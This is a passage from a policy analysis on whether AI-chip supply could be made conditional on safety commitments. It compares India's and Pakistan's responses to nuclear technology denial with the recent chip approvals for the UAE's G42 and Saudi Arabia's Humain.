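ISRO began developing its own cryogenic engine in 1994. It had studied such engines as early as 1971, according to Frontline, so Russia's refusal to transfer the technology revived an old ambition. Russian engines carried Indian satellites from 2001. ISRO's first flight with its own engine failed in 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology. Indian officials had hoped to enter the commercial launch market by 2000.

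India took about four years to build its own supercomputer after the Cray refusal and about twenty to replace the Russian engine technology. One reason for the difference is that C-DAC could build PARAM from chips still on sale, whereas nobody would sell ISRO the know-how for a cryogenic engine. AI chips are more like the engine, because a country that cannot buy Nvidia's processors has to find another company's or learn to make them, and the best alternatives come from the same few factories as Nvidia's.

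### The nuclear deal of 2005 to 2008

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. The United States cut aid, military sales and some exports of dual-use goods, and Japan froze loans for new projects. France, the United Kingdom and Russia did not impose sanctions. The United States began lifting its sanctions that November.

Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister, and Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, then held 14 rounds of talks over two years. According to *Shakti 25 Years On*, edited by Nayan (2025) and published by an Indian defence institute, the United States wanted India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop producing material for weapons, limit its nuclear and missile forces, adopt strict export controls and resume talks on the causes of its conflict with Pakistan. India kept its weapons and accepted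 no limit on them, but the talks prepared the way for a different offer.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to reopen civil nuclear trade. Both governments had to change something. Bush needed Congress to amend American law and the NSG to make an exception to its rule requiring full-scope safeguards. India made these commitments:

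- *Separation.* India would divide its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors, running or under construction, under international safeguards by 2014. The Congressional Research Service counted only eight of these as new, since the other six would have been under safeguards anyway.
- *Inspection.* Safeguards on the civil facilities would be permanent. India would also sign an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The version that entered into force in 2014 is much narrower than the standard one.
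- *Export controls.* India would bring its rules and control lists into line with those of the NSG and MTCR. It had passed a law against spreading weapons of mass destruction in 2005.
- *Testing.* India would continue the moratorium on tests that it had declared by itself in 1998.

Under the agreement, India itself decided which facilities were civil. It kept eight power reactors outside inspection, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use. Singh assured parliament that the plan would not limit the weapons programme, in a speech Outlook India published as *No Capping Of Our Strategic Programme*. India closed the CIRUS reactor in 2010, but by then its Dhruva reactor had been producing plutonium for 25 years.

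The quarrel over Tarapur shaped what India asked for in return. It wanted assurances of uninterrupted fuel supply, American support for a strategic fuel reserve, and the right to take "corrective measures" if supplies stopped. In the model used earlier, the assurances were meant to lower *q*, the chance of a cut-off despite compliance, while a reserve raises *F*, what the buyer has left after a cut-off. A reserve makes permanent safeguards easier to accept, but it also weakens the threat of a cut-off meant to enforce them. Nobody has proposed anything similar for AI chips, which lose much of their value in storage.

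The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the waiver on 6 September 2008. The waiver listed the test moratorium among India's voluntary steps but did not specify what would happen if India tested. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, later wrote that the waiver had respected India's red lines, including no periodic review of its behaviour. American law was stricter, since a 2006 act would end the US exemption for India if it tested again.

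India soon signed nuclear agreements with several countries and could import uranium, which eased a shortage that had held back some of its plants. The United States had rewritten a global rule partly to sell reactors to India, but a decade and a half later it had sold none. A 2010 Indian law on liability for accidents deterred foreign companies, and the Fukushima disaster the next year strengthened local opposition. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that India still had not removed obstacles to buying American reactors, despite written commitments to do so. India did not overhaul the liability law until 2025, according to Sansanwal in *Back in Play*.

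### What India changed and what it refused

India joined the other regimes in quick succession: the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, and the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, in January 2018. Later that year the United States moved India into the same export category as its close allies. China's opposition still kept India out of the NSG, which decides by consensus.

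The table compares the main demands that suppliers made after 1974 with what India did.

| Demand | India's response by 2018 |
|---|---|
| Join the NPT, or accept safeguards on all facilities | Refused; accepted them on civil facilities of its own choosing |
| Sign the test-ban treaty | Refused; kept a voluntary moratorium |
| Stop making nuclear material for weapons | Refused; agreed to work towards a treaty |
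| Limit its nuclear and missile forces | Accepted no limit; declared that it would not use nuclear weapons first |
| Control sensitive exports | Passed a new law and adopted the regimes' control lists |

India conceded most on exports, where suppliers asked it to give up the least. It had little wish to sell the most sensitive items. Homi Sethna, who ran the nuclear programme in the 1970s, told American diplomats that India had turned down requests for sensitive technology from Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. Sethna had reason to publicise this restraint, but no Indian sales comparable to Pakistan's sales of centrifuge technology have come to light. The deal therefore mostly turned an existing practice into law.

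It is also hard to credit the American offer alone for India's 2005 act, which responded to a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution requiring every country to have effective controls on weapons technology. But the resolution did not require countries to adopt the NSG and MTCR lists. India adopted them while still outside both groups, as part of its understandings with the United States, which is better evidence that the prospect of access and membership mattered.

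Neither sanctions nor rewards got India to limit its nuclear weapons program. India has not tested since 1998, and the 2006 act gives it another reason not to. But it announced its testing moratorium before it had any agreement with Washington, so the deal can at most have helped preserve it. The waiver may even have made weapons production easier, because once India could import uranium for its civil reactors, it could reserve more of its own scarce supply for military ones.

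India might accept or reject an AI safety condition, depending on what it required. A duty to publish safety frameworks or report incidents looks fairly similar to export-control law, and India might accept it in return for a secure supply of chips and a vote on the standards. A foreign veto over which models Indian developers could train would look more like full-scope safeguards, which India rejected. The separation plan suggests a likely compromise, in which India would allow inspection of commercial data centres but not military ones. A supplier worried about dangerous models would then be unable to inspect some of the developers that worried it most.

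### Self-reliance or delay

Many Indians believe that denial made the country self-reliant. Sethna later said that the refusal of foreign help had helped the nuclear programme by forcing Indian engineers to learn. The record partly supports this. After Canada left, Indian engineers redesigned the Canadian reactor and gradually enlarged it from 220 megawatts to 700. C-DAC grew from a small team to an institution of 200 people in about four years. ISRO became one of the few space agencies able to build a cryogenic engine.

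The opposing view is that denial mainly slowed India down. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, recalls that the founder of the nuclear programme promised 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. In 2024 India had 7,425 megawatts, which provided about 3% of its electricity. Tellis accepts that sanctions caused long delays and extra costs, but points out that this explanation for the shortfall contradicts the claim that the programme was always self-reliant.

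But Tellis also describes causes that had little to do with sanctions. Reactors were expensive, land was hard to acquire, and engineers found faults in Indian designs during or after construction. Building reactors one or two at a time also kept costs high. If denial had been the main obstacle, nuclear power should have grown quickly after the waiver, but it didn't. The India Forum (2019) put capacity at 6,780 megawatts at the end of 2018, or 1.9% of the country's total, and called the outcome far short of what the deal's supporters had promised. Reactors take many years to build, and the liability law and Fukushima also hindered expansion, so the slow growth doesn't show that sanctions were harmless, but it does suggest that they account for much less than the whole delay.

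Both views seem partly right. Denial gave Indian organisations a reason to build things they would otherwise have bought, and they usually succeeded, but late and often with imported parts. When foreign suppliers returned, India generally bought from them again, which suggests that a supplier could regain influence after a cut-off. Cut-offs look less promising as a way to change policy, because India did not give up its weapons programme to end one in any of these cases.

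The offer of access worked better than denial, but timing and politics explain some of its success. By 2005 India had a fast-growing economy, and Washington wanted a partner against China. The Indian strategist Chellaney goes further in *The Global Swing State*, arguing that the 1998 tests set in motion the lifting of most American technology sanctions. On this view, India gained access by defying the condition until suppliers dropped it. The argument leaves out the export law and safeguards that India had to provide. But other governments could see that the NSG had waived its central rule for a country that had tested nuclear weapons twice and never joined the NPT. A large importer of AI chips might conclude that it could also refuse the conditions and wait for a better offer.

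## Pakistan's response to cut-offs, compared with South Korea and Taiwan

India could wait for better terms partly because it never depended heavily on the United States. Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan depended on it more, to different degrees. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents, American analysts estimated in December 1975 that Pakistan and Taiwan could each have a nuclear device as early as 1978, and South Korea by 1979. The United States pressed all three to stop. South Korea and Taiwan ended their weapons work, while Pakistan continued and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

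### Two laws and a French plant

After Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French company for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

Congress responded to the spread of nuclear technology with the Symington Amendment of 1976, on uranium enrichment, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977, on reprocessing. Each barred certain economic and military aid to countries that received the technology it covered, according to an American government paper published by the National Security Archive. The president could waive the Symington Amendment only by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests and that the country had given reliable assurances that it would not develop nuclear weapons.

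The Carter administration quietly stopped development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 over the French plant. It also pressed France to withdraw. France proposed changing the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unsuitable for weapons. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused, which convinced the French that Pakistan wanted a bomb. France cancelled the sale in 1978. That October, the administration said it was ready to resume aid, with $37 million in development agreements and $40 million in food.

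The pressure had closed off the plutonium route, but Pakistan was already pursuing uranium enrichment. A. Q. Khan, whose network later supplied Iran and Libya, had stolen centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, while working in the Netherlands. *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019) notes that the United States had worked with the Dutch, British and West German governments since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret. Khan's network bought the parts separately, and many had ordinary industrial uses. British officials discovered that it was buying inverters, which regulate the power supply to centrifuges, but they acted too late to stop the purchase, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own.

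American analysts had been watching for plutonium. In April 1978 the CIA judged that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. Nine months later, intelligence officials warned that Pakistan might soon have all the essential parts for a centrifuge plant. When the American ambassador confronted Zia with the evidence, Zia offered to let American experts visit any site in the country, but Pakistan's foreign ministry then refused because India did not accept inspections either.

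In March 1979 the United States warned Zia that it would apply the Symington Amendment, and in April it announced that it was cutting off aid. Pakistan kept building its enrichment plant at Kahuta. It had little aid to lose, and American officials had already concluded that even a larger aid programme would not give them decisive leverage. They also decided to impose no penalties beyond those the law required. When the American envoy Gerard Smith asked European governments to take a similar position that November, they showed little enthusiasm.

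### More aid, less pressure

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that the American defence secretary told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, in January 1980 that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for now. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration then arranged $3.2 billion over six years and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the Symington Amendment.

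The new package averaged more than $500 million a year, so the United States had far more aid to withdraw than in 1979, but it had become much less willing to do so. In 1982, U.S. officials showed Zia evidence that Pakistani agents had sent designs for nuclear weapon parts to foreign manufacturers. Zia conceded that the information must be true, then denied everything. The aid continued even though, by December, Secretary of State George Shultz was telling President Reagan there was overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his assurances.

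In 1984 American officials tried to set a clearer limit. Zia had told the ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, a level suitable for reactor fuel. Weapons usually need about 90%. The limit was generous, because reaching 5% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a dispute over how to enforce it. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the American arms control agency, wanted Reagan to threaten explicitly to end aid. Reagan's letter to Zia instead warned that enriching above 5% would have serious implications for the security relationship. Zia's reply denied any intention of building a bomb and did not mention the 5% limit. In 1986 Adelman told the White House that Zia had lied about keeping to it.

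Congress tried again in 1985. Senator John Glenn wanted to require the president to certify, as a condition of further aid, that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The administration's supporters won a weaker version, the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. The president could still certify this if Pakistan was making the parts for a device.

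The law also gave US officials a reason not to learn too much about Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Wilson Center reports that they feared a truthful account from Pakistan would make certification impossible. In 1987 a court convicted Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman, of offences connected with an attempt to buy material for the enrichment plant. Reagan certified Pakistan again that year. According to the National Security Archive, Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983, and over the next two years it tested a device without a nuclear explosion.

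Detection was therefore not the main problem. A supplier that detects every breach but acts on only one in ten gives the buyer a 10% chance of losing its supply, well below the 19% needed in the earlier illustrative case.

### The cut-off of 1990 and the tests of 1998

In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify Pakistan, and most economic and military aid stopped. The United States also withheld 28 F-16s that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for, and did not settle the dispute over the money until 1998.

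Pakistani officials said the country stopped producing weapon-grade uranium in 1991. If so, the cut-off may have helped cause the pause. But Pakistan kept the uranium it had already made and continued building a reactor at Khushab that could produce plutonium for weapons. It also had less reason to trust American promises after being denied aircraft it had paid for.

After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, President Clinton offered Pakistan economic and military help if it did not test, but it tested on 28 and 30 May. A 1994 law then required the same sanctions on Pakistan as on India. Congress soon began to relax them, as Rennack (2002) describes in *India and Pakistan*. In July it exempted agricultural credits so that American farmers could compete in wheat auctions in which Pakistan was a major buyer. In October it gave Clinton the power to waive many of the other sanctions for a year,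 which he used within weeks.

Some restrictions were still in place when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made Washington need Pakistan again because of Afghanistan. Eleven days later, President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the nuclear tests. The United States also rescheduled $379 million of Pakistan's debt and proposed $600 million in assistance. This relief was valuable because Pakistan's government was spending 60% of its revenue on debt, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Pakistan did not have to give up its weapons or sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. It later bought new F-16s under the close American monitoring described earlier.

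In February 2004 Khan publicly confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Four months later the United States named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, which made it easier for Pakistan to obtain American military equipment. Pakistan had by then recovered American support twice because of events in Afghanistan, without meeting the nuclear conditions. Its government could reasonably have concluded that being useful to Washington mattered more than complying with them.

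### What China supplied

Pakistan also had a supplier that shared its rivalry with India. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) describes an exchange that began after Khan met Chinese nuclear officials at Mao Zedong's funeral in 1976. Pakistan helped China build an enrichment plant, and China supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In a written account reported by *The Washington Post* in 2009, Khan said China also gave Pakistan a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1982. Khan had reason to show that governments were behind the trade, but American officials had suspected Chinese help with weapons since the 1980s.

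In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. The United States decided against sanctions in 1996, after China promised not to help nuclear facilities outside international inspection.

Before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004, China agreed to build two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. It later supplied two more at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi despite the group's full-scope safeguards rule, relying on the exemption for older contracts. The reactors are under international safeguards, so Pakistan cannot freely use them to produce material for weapons. By 2023 nuclear power provided about a sixth of Pakistan's electricity, a far larger share than in India. Pakistan got its reactors without a separation plan or a waiver like India's.

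### Why South Korea and Taiwan gave way

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops from the country. South Korea then agreed to buy a French reprocessing plant. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger about $250 million in loans and guarantees for a power reactor, and eventually that it would endanger the whole security relationship. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976 and suspended its organised weapons programme later that year.

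Taiwan began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure, it promised in September 1976 not to reprocess fuel. In 1977 the United States demanded that it dismantle its reprocessing work and shut down a Canadian-supplied research reactor, and Taiwan largely complied. It later restarted the reactor and, in the 1980s, began building another facility that could separate plutonium. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington used his evidence to make Taiwan shut the reactor permanently and dismantle the new facility.

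The table compares conditions when the United States applied pressure.

| | Pakistan | South Korea, 1975–76 | Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American protection | No firm guarantee against India and no garrison | Defence treaty and about 40,000 troops | Defence treaty until 1980, then mainly American arms |
| Economic dependence | Aid and loans; fairly little trade | About 30% of exports went to the United States | About two-fifths of exports went there in 1988; imported reactor fuel |
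| Main threat | India, which had defeated it in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974 | North Korea | China, a nuclear power since 1964 |
| Outside suppliers | Khan's network and China | France and Canada, which did not defy Washington | Few, especially after it lost diplomatic recognition |
| Washington's competing need | Access to Afghanistan in the 1980s and after 2001 | Stability in Korea, which also favoured restraint | Better relations with China, which also favoured restraint |

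All three governments feared a stronger or hostile neighbour, so the severity of the threat does not by itself explain the different outcomes. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection, and losing its support could have left them less safe even with a bomb, whereas Pakistan had no comparable protection to lose. In March 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, concluded that only a bold security initiative could meet Pakistan's needs. State Department officials proposed $290 million in military and economic aid, but colleagues rejected it as an attempt to buy Pakistan off.

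Protection, trade and outside suppliers all favoured American pressure in the cases where it worked, so their effects are hard to separate with only three countries. Pakistan's history gives somewhat better evidence about the effect of Washington's competing needs. American enforcement weakened in 1980, returned in 1990 and weakened again in 2001, each time following events in Afghanistan. But enforcement in 1990 did not reverse the nuclear programme, perhaps because Pakistan could already make a weapon by then.

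Even in South Korea and Taiwan, pressure ended the weapons programmes but not all interest in the technology. Taiwan had to be stopped twice. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

### The sanctions that nobody had to impose

If researchers judge sanctions only by cases like Pakistan, they miss countries that never began a programme because they expected to be punished. Miller (2014) tried to account for those countries in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, which combined a global statistical analysis covering 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

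Miller found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions had generally failed to stop programmes already under way but had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting them. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed tended to fail. In Miller's later book, sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases after a programme had begun.

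This selection effect could be large. Suppose that 20 governments are considering a nuclear weapons programme, and the threat of sanctions persuades 12 not to start. The other eight go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the programmes that started, the success rate is one in eight, although the policy prevented or stopped 13 of the 20.

But the visible record would look the same if those 12 governments would never have started nuclear weapons programmes anyway. Nicholas Miller of Brown University therefore compared states that depended heavily on the United States with those that did not, before and after the change in American law. He reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, and that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

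South Korea and Taiwan began their nuclear programmes before the laws of the 1970s, so they may not have expected such severe pressure. This helps explain how they responded, but not why Pakistan reacted differently, since its programme also began before those laws. Pakistan's weaker dependence on American protection seems more important.

In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann asked whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, explained part of the change. Miller replied that dependence on the United States still mattered in statistics that accounted for treaty membership, but agreed that the two effects were hard to separate. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main nuclear exporters had begun coordinating their controls at about the same time. Miller answered that export controls should also have restrained countries outside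 the American sphere, but several of them still started programmes.

Macdonald's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Miller had much better evidence of what American officials threatened than of how foreign leaders understood the threats. Taiwan's leaders, for example, may have believed the United States would punish Taiwan but thought they could keep the work secret, or they may have feared that Washington would abandon Taiwan whatever they did. Miller accepted that more evidence from inside these governments would have strengthened the book.

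Jayita Sarkar objected that American policy had too many exceptions, including Pakistan, to count as consistent. Miller replied that the policy had still become much stricter. Both points seem right, because a threat can deter many countries without being credible to the few that Washington needs most.

### Why a threat also needs a promise

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examined West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argued that a stronger partner's promise of protection, a common explanation for why allies give up such weapons, may not be enough, because an ally can never be certain the promise will last. The stronger partner may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally seeks a bomb, while assuring it that protection will continue otherwise.

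Miller (2016), in a generally favourable review of Gerzhoy's theory in *Article Review 50*, notes that American protection alone did not stop 12 of 27 protected states from exploring or pursuing nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But Miller asks how much assurance an ally needs, since West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and still had doubts. The theory also doesn't explain why allies start nuclear programmes if they can foresee American pressure to stop. Miller suggests that West Germany did not expect this pressure because the United States had not yet built a reputation for enforcing its nonproliferation policy.

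Pakistan faced no believable threat for most of the 1980s and did not get the guarantee against India that it wanted. In the roundtable discussed by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe argues that rewards offered to Pakistan failed because it expected to receive them whether or not it stopped its weapons work. An offer of chips would fail for the same reason if the buyer expected the supplier to sell them anyway.

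### What carries over to AI safety

Asking a country to test its AI models is a much smaller demand than asking it to give up a nuclear weapon. Bhutto had said Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb, and no government is likely to accept that kind of hardship to avoid a safety test. Pakistan's refusal is therefore weak evidence that importers would reject AI safety terms. Its case is more relevant to a government that sees advanced AI as essential to its defence and believes the terms would hold it back.

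Withholding chips is a much smaller threat than withdrawing troops. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their survival as well as for technology. Washington would be unlikely to risk an alliance because a company in Seoul had not tested a model properly. South Korea's and Taiwan's compliance shows what very strong pressure can achieve, but it is weaker evidence that the prospect of losing chips would have the same effect.

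America's enforcement record is more directly relevant. Pakistan was breaking its promises about nuclear weapons, the United States had strong evidence, and Congress had written the penalties into law, but presidents still put other goals first. A missed safety test is less alarming and harder to prove, so presidents would find it easier to overlook if the importer offered a military base or large investments. A supplier could reduce this risk by letting an independent body judge compliance, as Belfield and O'Keefe propose, but governments would still have to act on its findings.

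The wording of the Pressler Amendment also shows the risk of certifying too narrow a condition. If a condition on compute access requires a president to certify only that an importing country has a testing law, the president can sign every year without asking whether the tests are any good. Certification should cover what developers do, and certifying officials should not be able to protect a deal by avoiding evidence.

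Miller's findings support setting the terms early, before a country has a frontier developer to lobby against them. But compliance at that stage is weak evidence that the terms work, because the country gives up little by complying. Researchers would have to see how the country behaved once it had a developer with something to lose, and compare it with similar countries that did not face the condition.

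The importer would also need a continuing reason to cooperate. Inspectors could confirm that Taiwan had shut its reactor, but a developer that tests one model carefully can neglect the next. Miller (2019) recommends giving countries prompt and meaningful relief when they accept a nuclear bargain, and not withholding it over unrelated disputes. For AI, that would mean delivering chips on time to a country that kept its safety commitments, even during a trade dispute.

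## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips granted on conditions

No supplier has yet required a country's developers to test their AI models before selling it chips. The UAE is the closest case. Its leading AI company, G42, wanted American chips. It gave up Chinese business, accepted terms on "responsible AI" and published a safety framework, and then received the chips.

| Date | Step | Terms on how G42 builds or tests models |
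|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | G42 says it will phase out Chinese hardware, then that it has sold its stakes in Chinese companies | None |
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests in G42 under an assurance agreement | "Responsible AI" terms, unpublished |
| May 2024 | G42 signs the Seoul commitments | Test models and publish a safety framework |
| September 2024 | G42 is adopting Microsoft's responsible-AI policies | Adversarial testing and safety plans |
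| February 2025 | G42 publishes its framework | Capability thresholds, safeguards and audits |
| May 2025 | The two governments announce an AI partnership | None announced |
| November 2025 | Washington approves a large chip purchase by G42 | None announced |
| Early 2026 | G42 announces a system for tracking its chips | None |
| July 2026 | Washington lets G42 buy AI chips without a licence | None |

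All the steps on model safety came before March 2025, and the large grants of chips came later. G42 made most of its safety promises while Joe Biden was president and published its framework less than three weeks after Donald Trump took office. It got most of its access to chips under Trump, whose officials announced no safety terms.

### What G42 promised Microsoft

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. The two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, though neither government is a party to it. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

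The public descriptions list these subjects but don't quote the clauses. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests G42 must run, who decides whether it has broken a term, or whether it could lose chips for careless testing.

Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) reports that by that September G42 was adopting Microsoft's policies on the design and use of AI, including red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Microsoft linked this to the partnership and to "the commitments made to the U.S. and UAE governments". That phrase is the best public evidence that access to American technology depended partly on a safety commitment.

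Microsoft and G42's compliance committee met every quarter, and their staff reviewed progress every week. This gave Microsoft a closer view of G42 than most government inspectors could get of a developer. But Microsoft was also waiting for licences to equip its joint projects with G42, so it stood to lose if it reported a serious breach.

The trade terms were clearer. G42 said it would not do business with anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties, and it was moving its older public cloud systems to Microsoft's. The first promise was narrower than cutting ties with China, because many Chinese companies are not on the list.

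### G42's safety framework

G42 released its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit that the Seoul signatories had set as their deadline. METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, helped write it.

G42's framework lists two dangers to test for, help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. As METR quotes it, the biological threshold covers a model that could help someone with only introductory biology develop a weapon, or could help design new and much more damaging ones. G42 may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also test whether a model could speed up AI research, which is not on G42's list.

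G42 is supposed to strengthen its protections as a model becomes riskier, using one four-level scale for deployment and another for security. The deployment scale starts with basic safeguards and adds real-time monitoring, then phased release and adversarial testing. The security scale starts with a level for models that G42 could safely publish and rises to encryption and a requirement that several people approve access.

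A governance board oversees all this and investigates breaches. The four members G42 named all worked for the company: its chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. Outside scrutiny was to come from annual external reviews and a published transparency report.

G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) in October, eight months after the framework. It had set up a repository to track each model from the design stage, and 92% of full-time staff had taken basic training. A review committee could halt a project that posed unacceptable risks. Other parts were less advanced, as the top oversight council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", and G42 still described external audits as a future step.

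The report contains no results from biological or cyberattack tests on any model and no example of the committee delaying or stopping a project. A developer has good reason to keep the content of weapons tests private, but it could publish which model it tested, who ran the tests and whether the model crossed a threshold.

G42 does publish other evaluations. Its AraGen leaderboard scores models' Arabic answers for correctness, honesty and harmlessness, among other qualities, and its health company, M42, has a benchmark for clinical models. The technical report on K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university released with G42 in 2025, includes tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. These are useful, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, while the framework's thresholds concern what a model could help someone do. The difference matters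 because anyone can download K2 Think and try to train the refusals away.

There is good evidence that G42 built an organisation to carry out its framework, but much weaker evidence that the framework has changed a decision about a model.

### Chips in instalments, for G42 and Humain

The May 2025 partnership included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) said that 200 megawatts would open in 2026.

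Six months later, on 19 November 2025, the US government approved the first large purchases. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each company's approval alone exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic national cap of 50,000 H100s.

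The approved chips were still a small part of what the buyers wanted. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 35,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's capacity. Business Recorder reported that Humain said the same day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its approval covered about 6% of them. Selling in instalments helps a supplier enforce terms, because the buyer always has a larger order waiting.

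Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both approvals. It did not publish them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing them with the companies when Commerce announced the approvals. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived, a year after the partnership began.

G42 keeps the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. The environment screens staff, restricts access, logs activity and separates regulated systems from others. In early 2026 G42 announced plans for a system that would continuously verify where American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It also planned to use cryptography to track tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

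By April, the State Department described the secure environment as operational, while G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the tracking system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy now calls the tracking system a pilot. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called it voluntary.

If the system works, it could detect forbidden customers who rent the chips remotely, though a front company could still pass as an authorised customer. G42 has proposed it to enforce export controls, and its announcement does not cover whether a model is dangerous.

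Humain has made fewer public promises about safety. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the company in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit, and it was not among the twelve developers whose safety policies METR compared that December. Its public record is mostly about building and financing. It plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. In October 2026 it agreed an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The state oil company then completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

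Where Humain mainly houses American customers, their safety policies may matter more than its own. The same is true of G42 at Stargate UAE.

### Why G42 adopted the framework

The Seoul pledge best explains the timing, since G42 published just before the deadline. But signing did not ensure that a company would follow through. Eight of the twenty signatories were missing from METR's list in December 2025, including Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the state research body that makes the Falcon models. The institute had made the same pledge as G42 and answered to the same rulers, but had no comparable agreement with Microsoft. This is only one comparison, and the two organisations differ in other ways, but it suggests that G42's American ties mattered.

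Microsoft had direct influence on G42. It held a seat on G42's board, and G42 was already adopting Microsoft's policies five months before G42's framework appeared. The two companies' frameworks still differ, as Microsoft's also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced autonomy, and rates each risk from low to critical.

G42 may have adopted its safety framework to get chips, but Humain's approval counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Commerce authorised the same number of chips for both companies on the same day, with the same published conditions, although only G42 was on METR's list. The private conditions may have differed, but if Washington had regarded a safety framework as essential, it would presumably have asked Humain for one.

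But G42 could not have known this in 2024. The Biden administration was then asking foreign governments for assurances of "safe and secure use", and Microsoft was struggling to get licences for the partnership. A company in that position might well have adopted a safety policy in case it helped. A condition can influence a buyer that expects it, even if the supplier later stops caring about it.

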